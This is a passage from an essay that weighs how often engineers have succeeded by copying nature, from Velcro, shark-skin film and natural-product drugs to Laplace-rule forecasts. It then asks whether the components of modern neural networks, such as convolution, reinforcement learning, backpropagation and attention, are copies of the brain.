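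Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, reported only 12 percent similarity between the principles used in biology and in technology. The biggest difference was in the use of energy. For devices between a micrometre and a few centimetres in size, engineers solved about 70 percent of problems by manipulating energy, for example by heating a reaction to speed it up. (*Organismal Design and Biomimetics* gives the figure as 60 percent.) Organisms did so at most 5 percent of the time and relied far more on structure and information. An insect, for instance, senses the load on its outer skeleton through small holes that change shape under stress. Engineers avoid holes in loaded parts because cracks start there, so they stick on a strain gauge, which Vincent says is less sensitive.

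The study measured how closely existing solutions in nature and engineering resemble each other, so the 12 percent is not the rate at which engineers copied nature. As Vogel's cones show, some of that 12 percent may have arisen without copying. The other 88 percent is even less informative, because it combines designs that engineers tried and failed to copy, designs they never looked at, and designs they were right to ignore. Vincent took the gap as a sign of opportunity and urged engineers to borrow more. Tyler could just as well cite the same figure as evidence that machines usually end up unlike organisms.

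Vincent also used the word biomimetics more loosely than most of its critics do. *Clarity Amidst Ambiguity*, a paper on the field's terminology, quotes his group's definition, which includes any "copying or adaptation or derivation from biology". His view of flight was similar to Tyler's. Mongabay's *Biomimetics technology that mimcs nature* (2005) quotes Vincent's advice that someone who wants to fly should copy "the use of wings and aerofoils" rather than a bird.

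### How well the famous copies work

Velcro is the standard example of successful copying. History News Network's *Who Made Velcro?* tells how the Swiss engineer George de Mestral came back from a hunting trip in 1941 with burs on his trousers and in his dog's coat. Under a microscope, he saw that the burs had tiny hooks, which catch on fur. His fastener copies only the hooks and adds loops for them to catch on. The inventors of barbed wire similarly imitated the thorns of the Osage orange, a tree that farmers grew as hedging, and by 1880 De Kalb, Illinois, was producing 80 million pounds of the wire a year, according to *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*. The same page says that people seldom manage to imitate nature so directly.

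Adhesives modelled on the gecko have been harder to develop. A gecko's toes have microscopic hairs that get close enough to a wall for the weak attraction between molecules to hold the animal's weight, and the gecko can peel them off at will. Engineers have used this mechanism to build robots that climb walls. But a gecko's feet also clean themselves, while ordinary adhesives soon clog with dust. *Biological Engineering* still lists sticking to dirty surfaces among the abilities that artificial versions often fail to match.

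The lotus leaf cleans itself. Nothing water-based sticks to it, and a splash of water carries the dirt away. Manufacturers sell house paints that work the same way, but the paint has no living leaf underneath to repair its surface as it wears. *Biological Engineering* lists self-healing among the natural abilities that engineers have not matched.

The best-measured case is AeroSHARK, a film for airliners that copies shark skin. A shark's skin has fine grooves that line up with the flow of water and reduce friction. The film, developed by Lufthansa Technik and the coatings business of BASF, has ridges about 50 micrometres high that do the same in air. Lufthansa Group's *Flying more sustainably with "shark skin"* (2026) puts the fuel saving at about 1 percent, and Lufthansa Technik says that the airline LATAM confirmed this figure. Runway Girl Network (2026) reported that by April 2026 the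 film was on 31 aircraft and had saved more than 20,600 tonnes of fuel over 350,000 flight hours, or about 59 kilograms an hour. A Boeing 777 burns roughly seven tonnes an hour, so the saving is fairly close to the advertised 1 percent.

The film adds about 150 kilograms to a 777 and pays for itself in two to three years, according to Aviation Week's *Lufthansa Technik Targets Expanded Role For AeroShark Riblet Film*. Lufthansa Group (2026) announced the last phase of certification for the Airbus A330 in September. The film is a real but small success, a 1 percent improvement to an aircraft that engineers had already made work by other means.

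Small flapping drones copy much more of the animal. One prototype, modelled on a rhinoceros beetle, has hindwings that give way in a collision so it can keep flying. Another, modelled on a bird of prey, carries up to 0.8 kilograms. Being small helps these machines for the same reason that being large hindered people who tried to fly by flapping wings. If the motor shrinks in proportion to the rest of the machine, a machine one-tenth as long has about three times as much power relative to what flight requires.

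Some designs copied from nature have disappointed. *Biomimetics*, a Publishers Weekly review of a book by the science writer Brian Clegg, mentions a bulky Mercedes concept car modelled on the boxfish as one of his less successful examples. Lists seldom include failures like this, which makes it hard to count how often copying nature has worked.

### Medicine takes its products nearly whole

Medicine has a much better record of close copying. From the 1920s, doctors treated diabetes with insulin extracted from the pancreases of cattle and pigs. Since the 1980s, manufacturers have put the human insulin gene into microbes, which make the human protein. Many vaccines contain a weakened or killed germ, or a piece of one. In these cases the useful part of the product is the natural thing, or very close to it, so nobody had to work out a general principle and build a new device around it.

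Estimates of how many medicines come from nature vary. *Natural product-derived compounds in clinical trials and drug approvals* (Butler, Capon and colleagues, 2025) examined all 579 drugs approved worldwide from 2014 to 2024 and classed 56, or 9.7 percent, as natural products or drugs derived from them. Of the 45 small-molecule drugs of this kind launched up to June 2025, only six were unmodified natural compounds. For the other 39, chemists had altered natural compounds or made synthetic drugs based on them. For example, they developed a family of diabetes drugs from phlorizin, a compound found in plants.

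But Butler and colleagues define natural products narrowly, leaving out hormones and human proteins such as insulin. Their total also leaves out most of the large biological products, such as antibodies, proteins and vaccines, which rose from 21 percent of new approvals in 2014 to 43 percent in 2024. Many of these are heavily engineered, so they shouldn't all count as copies. Still, 9.7 percent probably understates how much medicine takes from living things.

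Newman and Cragg (2020), in *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades*, used broader categories for 1,881 drugs approved between 1981 and September 2019. *Bacterial Natural Product Drug Discovery for New Antibiotics* gives their breakdown for the 1,394 small molecules. Unaltered natural products made up 5 percent and modified ones 26 percent. Another 35 percent were synthetic, but either borrowed the active part of a natural compound or mimicked one. Purely synthetic drugs came to 33 percent, and the remaining 1 percent were plant mixtures. (*Occurrence of “Natural Selection” in Successful Small Molecule Drug Discovery* gives slightly different shares from the same survey.)

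The share of these drugs that came from nature is therefore 5, 31 or 67 percent, depending on what counts. The last figure is generous, partly because Newman and Cragg count most kinase inhibitors as mimics. These drugs, many of them for cancer, block an enzyme by taking the place of the molecule it normally binds, and a chemist could design one without borrowing from any natural remedy.

Their survey also includes a case where design did poorly. Combinatorial chemistry lets chemists make and test large numbers of related compounds without starting from a natural one. By their count, it produced only two approved drugs from scratch in 39 years, and they considered one of those a little speculative. But the method was unrivalled at improving molecules already known to work.

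Close copying probably works well in medicine because a drug has to act inside a living body. Some soil microbes already make molecules that poison neighbouring microbes, which is most of what an antibiotic has to do. Consistent with this explanation, natural products and their derivatives make up 70.6 percent of small-molecule antibacterial drugs, more than twice their share of small-molecule drugs in general.

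### Was biology too complex to copy until recently?

In an online forum, a critic of Tyler's essay offered another explanation for the poor record. The critic argued that engineers used to ignore biology because they knew almost nothing about it and had no tools for working on the scale of molecules. Living systems are too complex to understand at a glance, and modern imaging, molecular biology and computing were only now making it possible to see how they work and to reproduce them. The critic therefore considered past failures weak evidence about the future, and listed four successes: solar technology modelled on living things, dry adhesives based on the gecko, self-cleaning paint, and genetic algorithms, which improve a design by imitating mutation and selection.

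Tyler answered that this was basically his own argument. If copying a living thing has to wait for such tools, it will lag decades behind ordinary engineering, and he thought this was enough to forecast that designed AI would come before whole brain emulation. He added that industry already used engineered machine intelligence widely, while nobody could yet emulate a flatworm.

He was right that the critic had conceded the lag. His reply is strong on the question of which comes first, but weaker against the claim that the lag is shrinking. If the obstacle was ignorance of biology, then kidneys and beaver dams are poor guides to a time when researchers can read genomes and image single molecules. In that case the base rate is changing, and recent cases should count for more than old ones.

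### Counting the cases with Laplace's rule

Suppose we take the two lists at face value. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple rule for predicting the next case from a run of past ones:

chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2).

The rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of success and that, before seeing any cases, we consider all values of that chance equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of successes can't produce a forecast of 100 percent.

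Count a case as a "success" if engineers matched a natural capability without copying nature. Tyler listed six cases, from flight to submarines, and counted all six as successes. By the rule of succession, the probability that the next case will also be a success is (6 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 7/8, or about 88 percent. Adding the critic's four examples of copying makes it six successes in ten cases, which lowers the probability to 7/12, or about 58 percent.

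If we use these as the base rate in the earlier formula, and keep the invented figures of 60 percent for similarity and 50 percent for everything else, the chance that designed AI comes first falls from about 73 percent to 55 percent because of one forum comment with four links.

The definition of a copy matters as much as the choice of cases. The figure of 7/12 relies on each man's own judgment of which cases were copies. If only a scan or a replica counts, none of the ten is a copy, not even the gecko adhesive. If taking a working principle counts, flight must be classed as a copy because of the curved wing. If any hint from nature counts, submarines are probably copies too, since Vogel accepted streamlined bodies as a genuine case of copying.

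| What counts as a copy | Cases matched without copying | Forecast for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| A scan or replica | 10 of 10 | 11/12, or 92% |
| A working principle | 5 of 10 | 6/12, or 50% |
| Any hint from an organism | 4 of 10 | 5/12, or 42% |

The top row bears on whole brain emulation, and the lower rows bear on brain-inspired AI. The top row also depends heavily on leaving medicine out. Human insulin made by a microbe is about as exact as a copy can be, and a vaccine made from a killed germ is nearly as exact. With those two added, ten of twelve cases succeeded without a replica, and the forecast drops to 11/14, or 79 percent.

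These numbers don't deserve much trust, because Laplace's rule assumes the cases were drawn at random. Tyler chose his to show that engineers don't copy, and his critic chose four to show that they do. The forecast therefore depends largely on how many examples each side is willing to list. Vogel's examples of things that organisms lack add six more to Tyler's side: wheels, metal tools, weaving, spun rope, balloons and heat engines. That brings the count to 12 of 16 and raises the forecast to 13/18, or 72 percent. Adding the four cases of copying that Vogel accepts lowers it to 13/22, or 59 percent, almost exactly where it was before.

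Both lists also consist almost entirely of successes, and nobody seems to have counted the failed attempts, whether or not they were modelled on an organism. Vogel came closest to a fair count because he began with resemblances in general and asked how many were copies, but he was also arguing a case. *Against Biomimicry*, a reader's review of his book, describes its thesis as an argument against naive imitation. The review adds that the book's best examples borrow one aspect of an organism and adapt it, as designers did when they modelled chainsaw teeth on a beetle's jaws.

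### The reference class problem

Even someone compiling a complete and honest list would have to decide which cases belong on it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in 1866, when he pointed out that any individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. A man of fifty who smokes, runs marathons and lives in the mountains belongs to a group for each of those traits. Each group has its own death rate, and the statistics don't determine which one applies to him.

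In the 1940s the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed, as a rule of thumb, using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Each added condition makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. More recently, Alan Hájek has argued that people who define probability as a degree of belief, rather than a frequency, also face the problem of choosing a class, because they still have to decide which facts to base the belief on.

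Forecasters also struggle to decide which past cases to compare. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended judging a project by the record of similar ones, which Kahneman later called the outside view. His favourite example was a team he joined to write a school curriculum, which expected to need about two years and took eight. Comparable teams had needed seven years or more, and some had never finished. Everyone could agree on which projects were comparable in that case. When people can't agree, each side tends to choose the comparison group that favours its own conclusion, a habit some forecasters call reference class tennis.

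Machine intelligence can be put in more than one class. It belongs with flight and submarines if the class is "abilities that animals had first", but might belong partly with medicine if the class is "products that have to work with human beings". Reichenbach's rule would favor a narrower class, perhaps machines that do mental work. That class includes calculators and chess programs, which owe little to neurons, but it also includes neural networks, and people disagree about whether those are copies. The count of successes from copying is therefore most disputed in the most relevant class.

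I think most forecasters would recommend trying several reference classes to see how much the answers vary. Here they range from about 40 to over 90 percent. That range is too wide to settle the question, but it shows that much of the variation comes from how a copy is defined. Exact replicas have been rare however they are counted, at least outside medicine. Borrowed principles have been common enough that no list in this literature makes borrowing them look like a poor strategy.

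### When has copying paid?

The clearest thing the successful copies seem to have in common is that they stayed close to the scale of the original. Flapping works for a drone the size of a beetle but not for a man, and the grooves on an airliner are microscopic, like a shark's, even though the airliner is enormous. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* says that nobody is close to finding universal guidelines for scaling natural systems up or down, because the answer depends on how each system works.

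Copying also goes well when the engineer can use the organism's own material, as with insulin, or when the material hardly matters, as with a hook. It goes badly when it depends on a material that factories can't make cheaply. Spider silk, for example, is a protein whose building blocks are in a particular order, and Vogel noted that industry was bad at producing such molecules by the gram, let alone by the ton.

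Copying is also easier when the useful feature can be separated from the rest of the organism. De Mestral needed only one part of the bur. Vincent (2023) says in *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs* that an instrument for looking inside the skull can follow the egg-laying tube of a wood wasp with little change. That tube is also self-contained. The gecko's grip, by contrast, depends on structures at several scales, from the toe down to microscopic hairs, all working together. *Biological Engineering* describes layered structures like these as difficult and costly to manufacture in quantity.

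Depth of understanding also matters. *Biological Engineering* attributes many weak copies to engineers who do not know how the organism achieves its effect and rely on a superficial analogy. It recommends comparing many species that share an ability, which helps to separate what the ability requires from features peculiar to one animal. The Wright brothers did a rough version of this when they reasoned from insects, bats and birds. Vogel would add that engineers need to know what a feature is for, because a shape that helps an animal grow may not benefit a moulded product.

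These features summarize perhaps a dozen cases reasonably well, but they were picked out after the results were known, and nobody has tested them on new cases. Insulin is an exception to the last feature. Doctors were saving lives with it by 1922, about thirty years before Frederick Sanger worked out the order of its 51 amino acids, and even longer before anyone knew how it acts on a cell. They could use it without understanding it because they could extract it intact from animals.

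## Do today's neural networks count as copies of the brain?

Engineers who want to borrow intelligence from animals have to start from some idea of how a brain produces it, because they can't extract it intact the way doctors extracted insulin. The first neural networks were based on one such idea, and most of the AI that people use today runs on networks developed from them.

Neural networks are the most relevant case on record for the argument from flight. If engineers designed them and took only the name from biology, AI has already succeeded by design, as the airplane did, and the case supports the argument. If engineers copied them from the brain, they are its largest counterexample. Suppose there are three kinds of machine that do mental work: calculators, chess programs and neural networks. If all three were developed without copying, Laplace's rule gives an 80 percent chance (4/5)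 that the next kind will be too. If neural networks were copied, the chance is 60 percent (3/5).

A single paper can contain both answers. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list connectionism, which builds intelligence out of networks of simple units, under de novo AI, but they also say that AI imported neural networks from neuroscience. These statements can both be true if the first is about what the machines are now and the second is about where the idea came from.

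So we can ask three questions about each component of a modern network. Did its inventors get the idea from the brain? Does it work the way the brain does? Would engineers probably have found it anyway? The last answer is the least certain, because it is about a history that didn't happen. The airplane's curved wing, for example, came partly from birds and works the way a bird's wing does, but anyone with a wind tunnel would eventually have noticed that curved plates lift better than flat ones.

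The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and his co-authors make the boldest claim for the brain. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), they trace the major leaps in AI to neuroscience, and say that each began with a specific insight from a specific finding, which somebody then engineered into an algorithm. The data scientist George Čevora came close to the opposite view in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he argued that networks resemble brains where their designers decided they should.

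### Units that add up their inputs

The basic unit of a neural network goes back to a 1943 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They assumed that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, and that it fires when the number of excitatory inputs active at once reaches a fixed threshold, unless an inhibitory input is also active. A cell with two excitatory inputs therefore computes "and" if its threshold is two, and "or" if its threshold is one.

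They used such cells to explain the illusion of heat that a cold object leaves when it touches the skin very briefly. A longer touch just feels cold. In their net, the cell for cold fires if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two time steps. The cell for heat fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago. It also fires if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but silent two steps ago, which is the pattern a brief cold touch produces.

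A unit in a modern network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* shifts the threshold. Training adjusts the weights and *b*. McCulloch and Pitts had assumed a net whose structure never changes, so the idea of adjustable weights came from others. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb emphasised the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, as the place where learning happens. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a machine that adjusted its weights according to whether its predictions were right. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, an essay by Zador, treats this way of learning as neuroscience's lasting contribution. Although the perceptron itself did not survive, networks still store what they learn in the strengths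 of their connections.

The idea came partly from the study of the brain. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out that biophysicists were already studying networks of neurons mathematically in 1943, and that the use of logic was new.

Neural networks copy the brain's mechanism much less faithfully. The science historian Matthew Cobb, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, calls the 1943 scheme "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. Maggots, for example, have a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that only signals how far the body has stretched, firing faster as the stretch increases. A modern network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Networks also reduce each synapse to a single number, while hundreds of kinds of molecules interact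 inside a real one, according to Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018).

Some of the differences matter less than they seem. Critics object that real neurons send all-or-nothing pulses while artificial units pass on continuous numbers. Čevora answered that a single pulse seldom has much effect, and that the rate of pulses seems to be what matters, which is a continuous number. He was equally sceptical of some claimed similarities. A popular choice for *f*, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Antikythera's *Learning* says basic neuroscience inspired it, since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Čevora objected that a ReLU's output can rise without limit, whereas a real neuron tires, or even dies, if it fires too much.

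Engineers would almost certainly have found the weighted sum by themselves. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher used one to tell iris species apart by their flower measurements. Expecting intelligence from a large network of such simple elements was a bigger step, and Stanford HAI credits that idea to neuroscience. Someone might instead have built learning machines, a different technology, from other mathematics. Čevora mentions polynomials, which can approximate the same functions.

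A historical link to neuroscience isn't enough to make something a copy of the brain, because the digital computer has the same ancestor as neural networks. Olshausen and Hillar, in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, trace both technologies to the 1943 paper, the only work John von Neumann cited in his 1945 report on computer design. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, also count the computer among the results of early efforts to build an artificial brain. If origins were enough, calculators and chess programs would be copies of the brain too, but they are the usual examples of machines that are not based on neurons.

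### Convolution and the cat's visual cortex

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Each cell responded to light in one small part of the visual field, and Hubel and Wiesel later found layers of cells that responded to increasingly complex patterns. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based a layered network, the neocognitron, on these results. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits, and its successors came to dominate computer vision.

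These are convolutional networks. They slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and record how strongly each patch matches it. One filter might respond to vertical edges wherever they occur. All the units that use a filter share its weights, so the network needs far fewer of them. For example, a layer with one unit for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image has 784 units. If every unit had its own connection to every pixel, the layer would need 784 × 784 weights, or about 615,000. With a single 5-by-5 filter, it needs 25.

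The design of convolutional networks clearly came from the visual cortex. Stanford HAI traces several features to it, including depth, a map-like arrangement and a step that pools the responses of neighbouring units. But Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, found that the data in Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper contradict weight sharing, in which units can share a filter only if each is a shifted copy of the others. The cat's cells varied in shape, and the areas they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel reported that these areas also grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Fukushima and his successors left out other properties of the cells, such as their sensitivity to motion and their preference for one eye.

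So one of the design's most useful features departed from the cat's brain. Čevora, however, thought there was good evidence that the brain does something similar. Either way, engineers kept the general arrangement and simplified it to suit a computer, much as Lilienthal kept the curve of a stork's wing but held the wing still.

Researchers would probably have reached convolution without the experiments on cats' vision, though perhaps later. Sliding a filter along a signal was already routine in electronics, and there is a good non-biological reason to share weights: a 7 is still a 7 when it moves to another part of the page. It is harder to say whether anyone would have stacked the filters in layers.

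### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed much of the theory around 1980, wanted to understand how animals learn as well as how to build machines that do. Their main method, temporal difference learning, keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward will follow each situation. After every step it calculates how far events differed from the estimate. Leaving out a factor that discounts distant rewards, this error is

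δ = *r* + *V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation),

where *r* is the reward just received. The method then changes the old estimate by a fraction of δ.

Suppose a rat hears a bell and then gets food worth 1. At first the bell predicts nothing, so the food produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After many trials the bell has a value of 1, and the food produces no error, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The error now comes with the bell, which the rat cannot foresee. If the food doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

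In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and others found the same pattern in cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The cells fire when an animal gets food it did not expect. After training, they fire at the cue for food instead, and pause briefly if the food doesn't come. The algorithm came before this finding, though the match is so close that it is easy to assume the reverse. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Sutton and Barto had described the signal "independently", yet two sentences later they call every item on their list an insight extracted from a neuroscience finding.

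The inspiration, then, was the behaviour of animals rather than their brains, and Gershman doubts that even behaviour contributed much. Sutton and Barto published major papers on animal conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same experiments, but only the second used temporal difference learning. Gershman reasons that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto would have had the algorithm in 1981. They spent the years between working out what problem a learner has to solve, and the solution turned out to describe animal learning too.

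Engineers had also been using similar methods for some time. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved its rating of a position by comparing it with the ratings of positions a few moves later. Someone would probably have worked out the general theory without research on rats. Yet of all the components, this one works most like something neuroscientists have measured in a brain.

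### Backpropagation

Training a network with many layers requires working out how much each weight contributed to an error. Backpropagation does this with the chain rule of calculus. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3, giving an output of 6 when the right answer is 5. A small change to the first weight changes the output by three times as much, and a small change to the second changes it by twice as much. The algorithm therefore lowers the weights in that proportion, say by 0.03 and 0.02. The output becomes 1.97 × 2.98, or about 5.87, and further steps bring it closer to 5.

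The correction to the first weight depends on the value of the second, which lies further along. A computer can look that value up, but according to Stanford HAI, a synapse can use only what is physically available to it, such as the activity of the two cells it joins, and nobody knows how the brain works out how much each of its 100 trillion synapses contributed to an error. Čevora thought that pairs of neurons, one sending signals forward and the other back, could do something equivalent, but he knew of no convincing demonstration. Antikythera's *Ourselves* is more hopeful and reports some evidence of related learning rules in the brain.

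Engineers found backpropagation without drawing on biology. Quanta Magazine credits the method to Paul Werbos and its wide influence to a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, and says it "wasn't directly based in neuroscience". Čevora traced the mathematics back to Newton. Zador and colleagues leave backpropagation off their 2026 list of leaps, although it made deep networks practical to train.

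But the people who made backpropagation popular were interested in minds and brains. David Rumelhart, who wrote the 1986 paper with Hinton, was a psychologist who used networks to model human thinking. Without that interest, there might have been few layered networks to train.

### Attention

Today's large language models are based on the transformer, a design that a team at Google introduced in 2017. In its central operation, called "attention", the network takes each word in a passage, scores how relevant the other words are to it, turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent, and blends information from the words in those proportions. For the word "its" in "the bird folded its wings", the network might give "bird" a score of 2 and "folded" a score of 0. Each share is proportional to *e* raised to the score, so if these were the only two candidates, "bird" would get 88 percent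 and "folded" 12 percent.

Zador's papers and an interview he gave differ on where the attention mechanism in transformers came from. The 2022 paper says that attention in the brain loosely inspired it. In the interview, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), he called transformers "almost a counterexample" to the successes of brain-inspired AI. He saw very little in them that he would expect to find in a brain, and attributed their success to how well they suit current graphics chips. The 2026 paper, which has 30 other authors, again counts attention among the brain-inspired successes, because the cortex also has to direct its processing resources selectively to what is relevant.

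Zador's remark in the interview fits the mechanism better. An animal attends to a few things because it can't process everything at once, but a transformer compares each word with the others, so a passage of 1,000 words can take up to a million comparisons. Zador and colleagues also noted in 2022 that these networks pass information forward through their layers, while brains rely heavily on loops.

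Engineers had a practical reason to invent attention. Early translation networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and they did badly on long sentences. Attention gives the network access to the original words as it translates, which is a natural remedy regardless of how the brain works.

Claims of biological inspiration need checking, as the history of another technique, dropout, shows. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. When Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues described the method at length in 2014, they said it was motivated by a theory about the role of sex in evolution. The Transmitter and Stanford HAI, however, both trace it to the randomness of real neurons.

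### Can a design decision also be a borrowing?

| Component | Idea from the brain? | Same mechanism? | Found anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum units with adjustable connections | Yes | Loosely | The unit, yes; the network, unclear |
| Convolution | Yes | Partly | Probably, but later |
| Reinforcement learning | Mostly from animal behaviour | Closely | Probably |
| Backpropagation | No | Unknown | It was |
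| Attention | Loosely, at most | No | Probably |

Neuroscience contributed most to the oldest components of today's neural networks. Zador and colleagues partly concede this in their 2022 paper when they write that the guidance AI gets from neuroscience often rests on decades-old findings. Their claim that neuroscience has driven AI is fair up to about 1980, but much harder to defend for the transformer.

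Čevora based his case partly on attempts to copy the brain more closely. In his view, detailed models of neurons, and networks that communicate in pulses as neurons do, had "failed profoundly" to give AI any advantage. That judgment now looks too sweeping. *Biological Engineering* reports that more realistic units can solve a problem with less computation, and Quanta Magazine describes preliminary work from 2024 in which networks learned better when their units fired at different rates. However, these more realistic designs have not displaced the simple unit.

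Čevora's main point, that the likeness comes from design decisions, is a weaker objection to Zador than it sounds, because a designer can also borrow from the brain. Fukushima did both if he arranged his network in layers because Hubel and Wiesel had found layers in a cat's brain. Čevora allows for this, since he credits some principles of biological intelligence, such as parallel and hierarchical processing, with the success of neural networks. His argument works better against people who treat a resemblance that a designer put there as proof that networks and brains are alike at some deeper level.

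Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) point out that the argument is limited because deep networks learn their computations from experience. A designer chooses the number of layers but not what each unit will respond to. If trained networks resemble brains in ways nobody specified, the designer's choices can't fully explain the resemblance.

### Comparing networks with brain recordings

Researchers look for such resemblances by giving a network and a brain the same material. For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins and colleagues (2014) showed monkeys 5,760 images of objects and recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They ran the same images through a network that they had optimised, without using the recordings, to recognise objects. Then they predicted each site's response from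 a weighted sum of the activity in one layer, and tested the predictions on images they had held back. The last layer accounted for about 48 percent of the variation that was not noise. A middle layer best matched V4, an earlier visual area.

A year later Güçlü and van Gerven found a similar progression in brain scans of people looking at photographs, with the network's early layers matching early visual areas and its late layers matching later ones. Čevora thought this was unsurprising, because neuroscientists already knew that the visual system recognises patterns in a hierarchy, and the network was a mathematical version of one. Gershman mentions that recent models predict activity in early visual areas only slightly better than an untrained model does, which supports Čevora's view. An untrained network has its layers and filters but has learned nothing, so most of the match in those areas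 must come from the architecture.

Language is a harder case for Čevora, because nobody modelled the transformer on the parts of the brain that handle speech. Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space*, recorded about 100 hours of everyday conversation from four epilepsy patients who had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons. They ran the conversations through Whisper, a transformer that turns speech into text, and fitted weighted sums of its internal activity to the signal at each electrode. These sums then predicted brain activity during hours of conversation left out of the fitting. The parts of Whisper that represent speech sounds predicted activity best in sensory and motor areas, and the parts that represent words predicted it best in higher language areas.

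The task may have produced this correspondence, since nobody built it into Whisper. Any system that turns sound into words, whether a cortex or a computer program, has to begin with sounds and end with words.

Training also doesn't always lead to the brain's solution. Mammals have grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around, and several groups had reported similar units in networks trained to keep track of position. Trafton's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* describes an MIT analysis of more than 11,000 such networks. Nearly 90 percent learned the task, but only about a tenth of those developed grid-like activity. These few needed very specific constraints that biological systems don't have, so the likeness came largely from the researchers' choices.

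### Why a likeness is weak evidence of copying

Birds, bats and pterosaurs (extinct flying reptiles) evolved wings separately, but all ended up with a thin, curved surface because only certain shapes fly well in air. Vogel explained most resemblances between organisms and machines the same way. Networks, through training, and brains, through evolution and experience, may likewise have arrived at similar solutions because they had to recognise the same objects or follow the same speech.

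This is why the recordings are such weak evidence of copying. Suppose that before seeing any data, we put the probability that a network's designers copied the brain at 50 percent. If a copy would show a given resemblance 90 percent of the time and an independent design would show it 80 percent of the time, finding the resemblance raises that probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent.

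A useless quirk shared by both systems would be much better evidence of copying. Mapmakers have sometimes drawn streets that don't exist so that they could recognise a rival's copy. Similarly, a camera with a blind spot exactly where the human eye has one would suggest that its designer had copied the eye.

Neural networks seem to have quirks of their own. Čevora notes that changes too small for people to notice can make a network misidentify the object in a picture, and that optical illusions that fool people did not fool the networks in one set of tests. He also describes a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. When the experimenters mixed up the textures, so that the sky might look like ground, the game stopped making sense to people. Networks needed far more practice than people to learn the original game, but they learned the altered version about as quickly as the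 original.

Gershman still finds convergence useful. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, as they did with dopamine, the algorithm is probably on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. But this is a way to check ideas engineers already have. He thinks more ideas have, on the whole, gone from AI to neuroscience than the other way.

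### Birds, blimps and brains

A contributor to an online forum used aviation to argue for the opposite classification. People who have seen only blimps would picture a small, fast balloon if they heard the Wrights' machine described as a smaller, faster flying machine. Telling them that it has wings, like a bird, would be far more helpful. On this view, people who call a chatbot "just an algorithm" make a similar mistake, because they picture a list of rules that somebody wrote by hand. A neural network is a large web of connections that grow stronger or weaker with experience, which is also a rough description of a brain.

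The contributor accepts nearly every difference between neural networks and brains that a neuroscientist would raise, including that brains probably don't use backpropagation, but compares these details to feathers, which airplanes fly without. More realistic models of neurons and learning rules exist, but larger numbers of simple units have worked better.

This is a good argument about which comparison will mislead a beginner least, but it is weaker as an argument about copying. Resemblance doesn't prove copying, and how close a resemblance seems depends on the alternative. An airplane stays up more like a bird than like a blimp, but it moves forward more like a blimp, since both have engines and propellers. Neural networks are more like brains than like handwritten rules in how they acquire their abilities, but they are closer to other computer programs in how they calculate their corrections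 and in the chips they run on.

None of the five components is strictly a copy. No one scanned a brain to make any of them, and engineers greatly changed the ideas they took from biology. "Designed AI", meaning AI whose workings do not come from the brain, isn't accurate either, because the units and their adjustable connections did come from there, and every later component depends on them. The computer scientist Ullman calls deep networks a "highly reductionist" way to model the circuits of the cortex, which reflects both what they take from the brain and how much they differ from it. "Brain-inspired AI" fits the three tests best, though the inspiration is mostly old and engineers supplied much of the rest.

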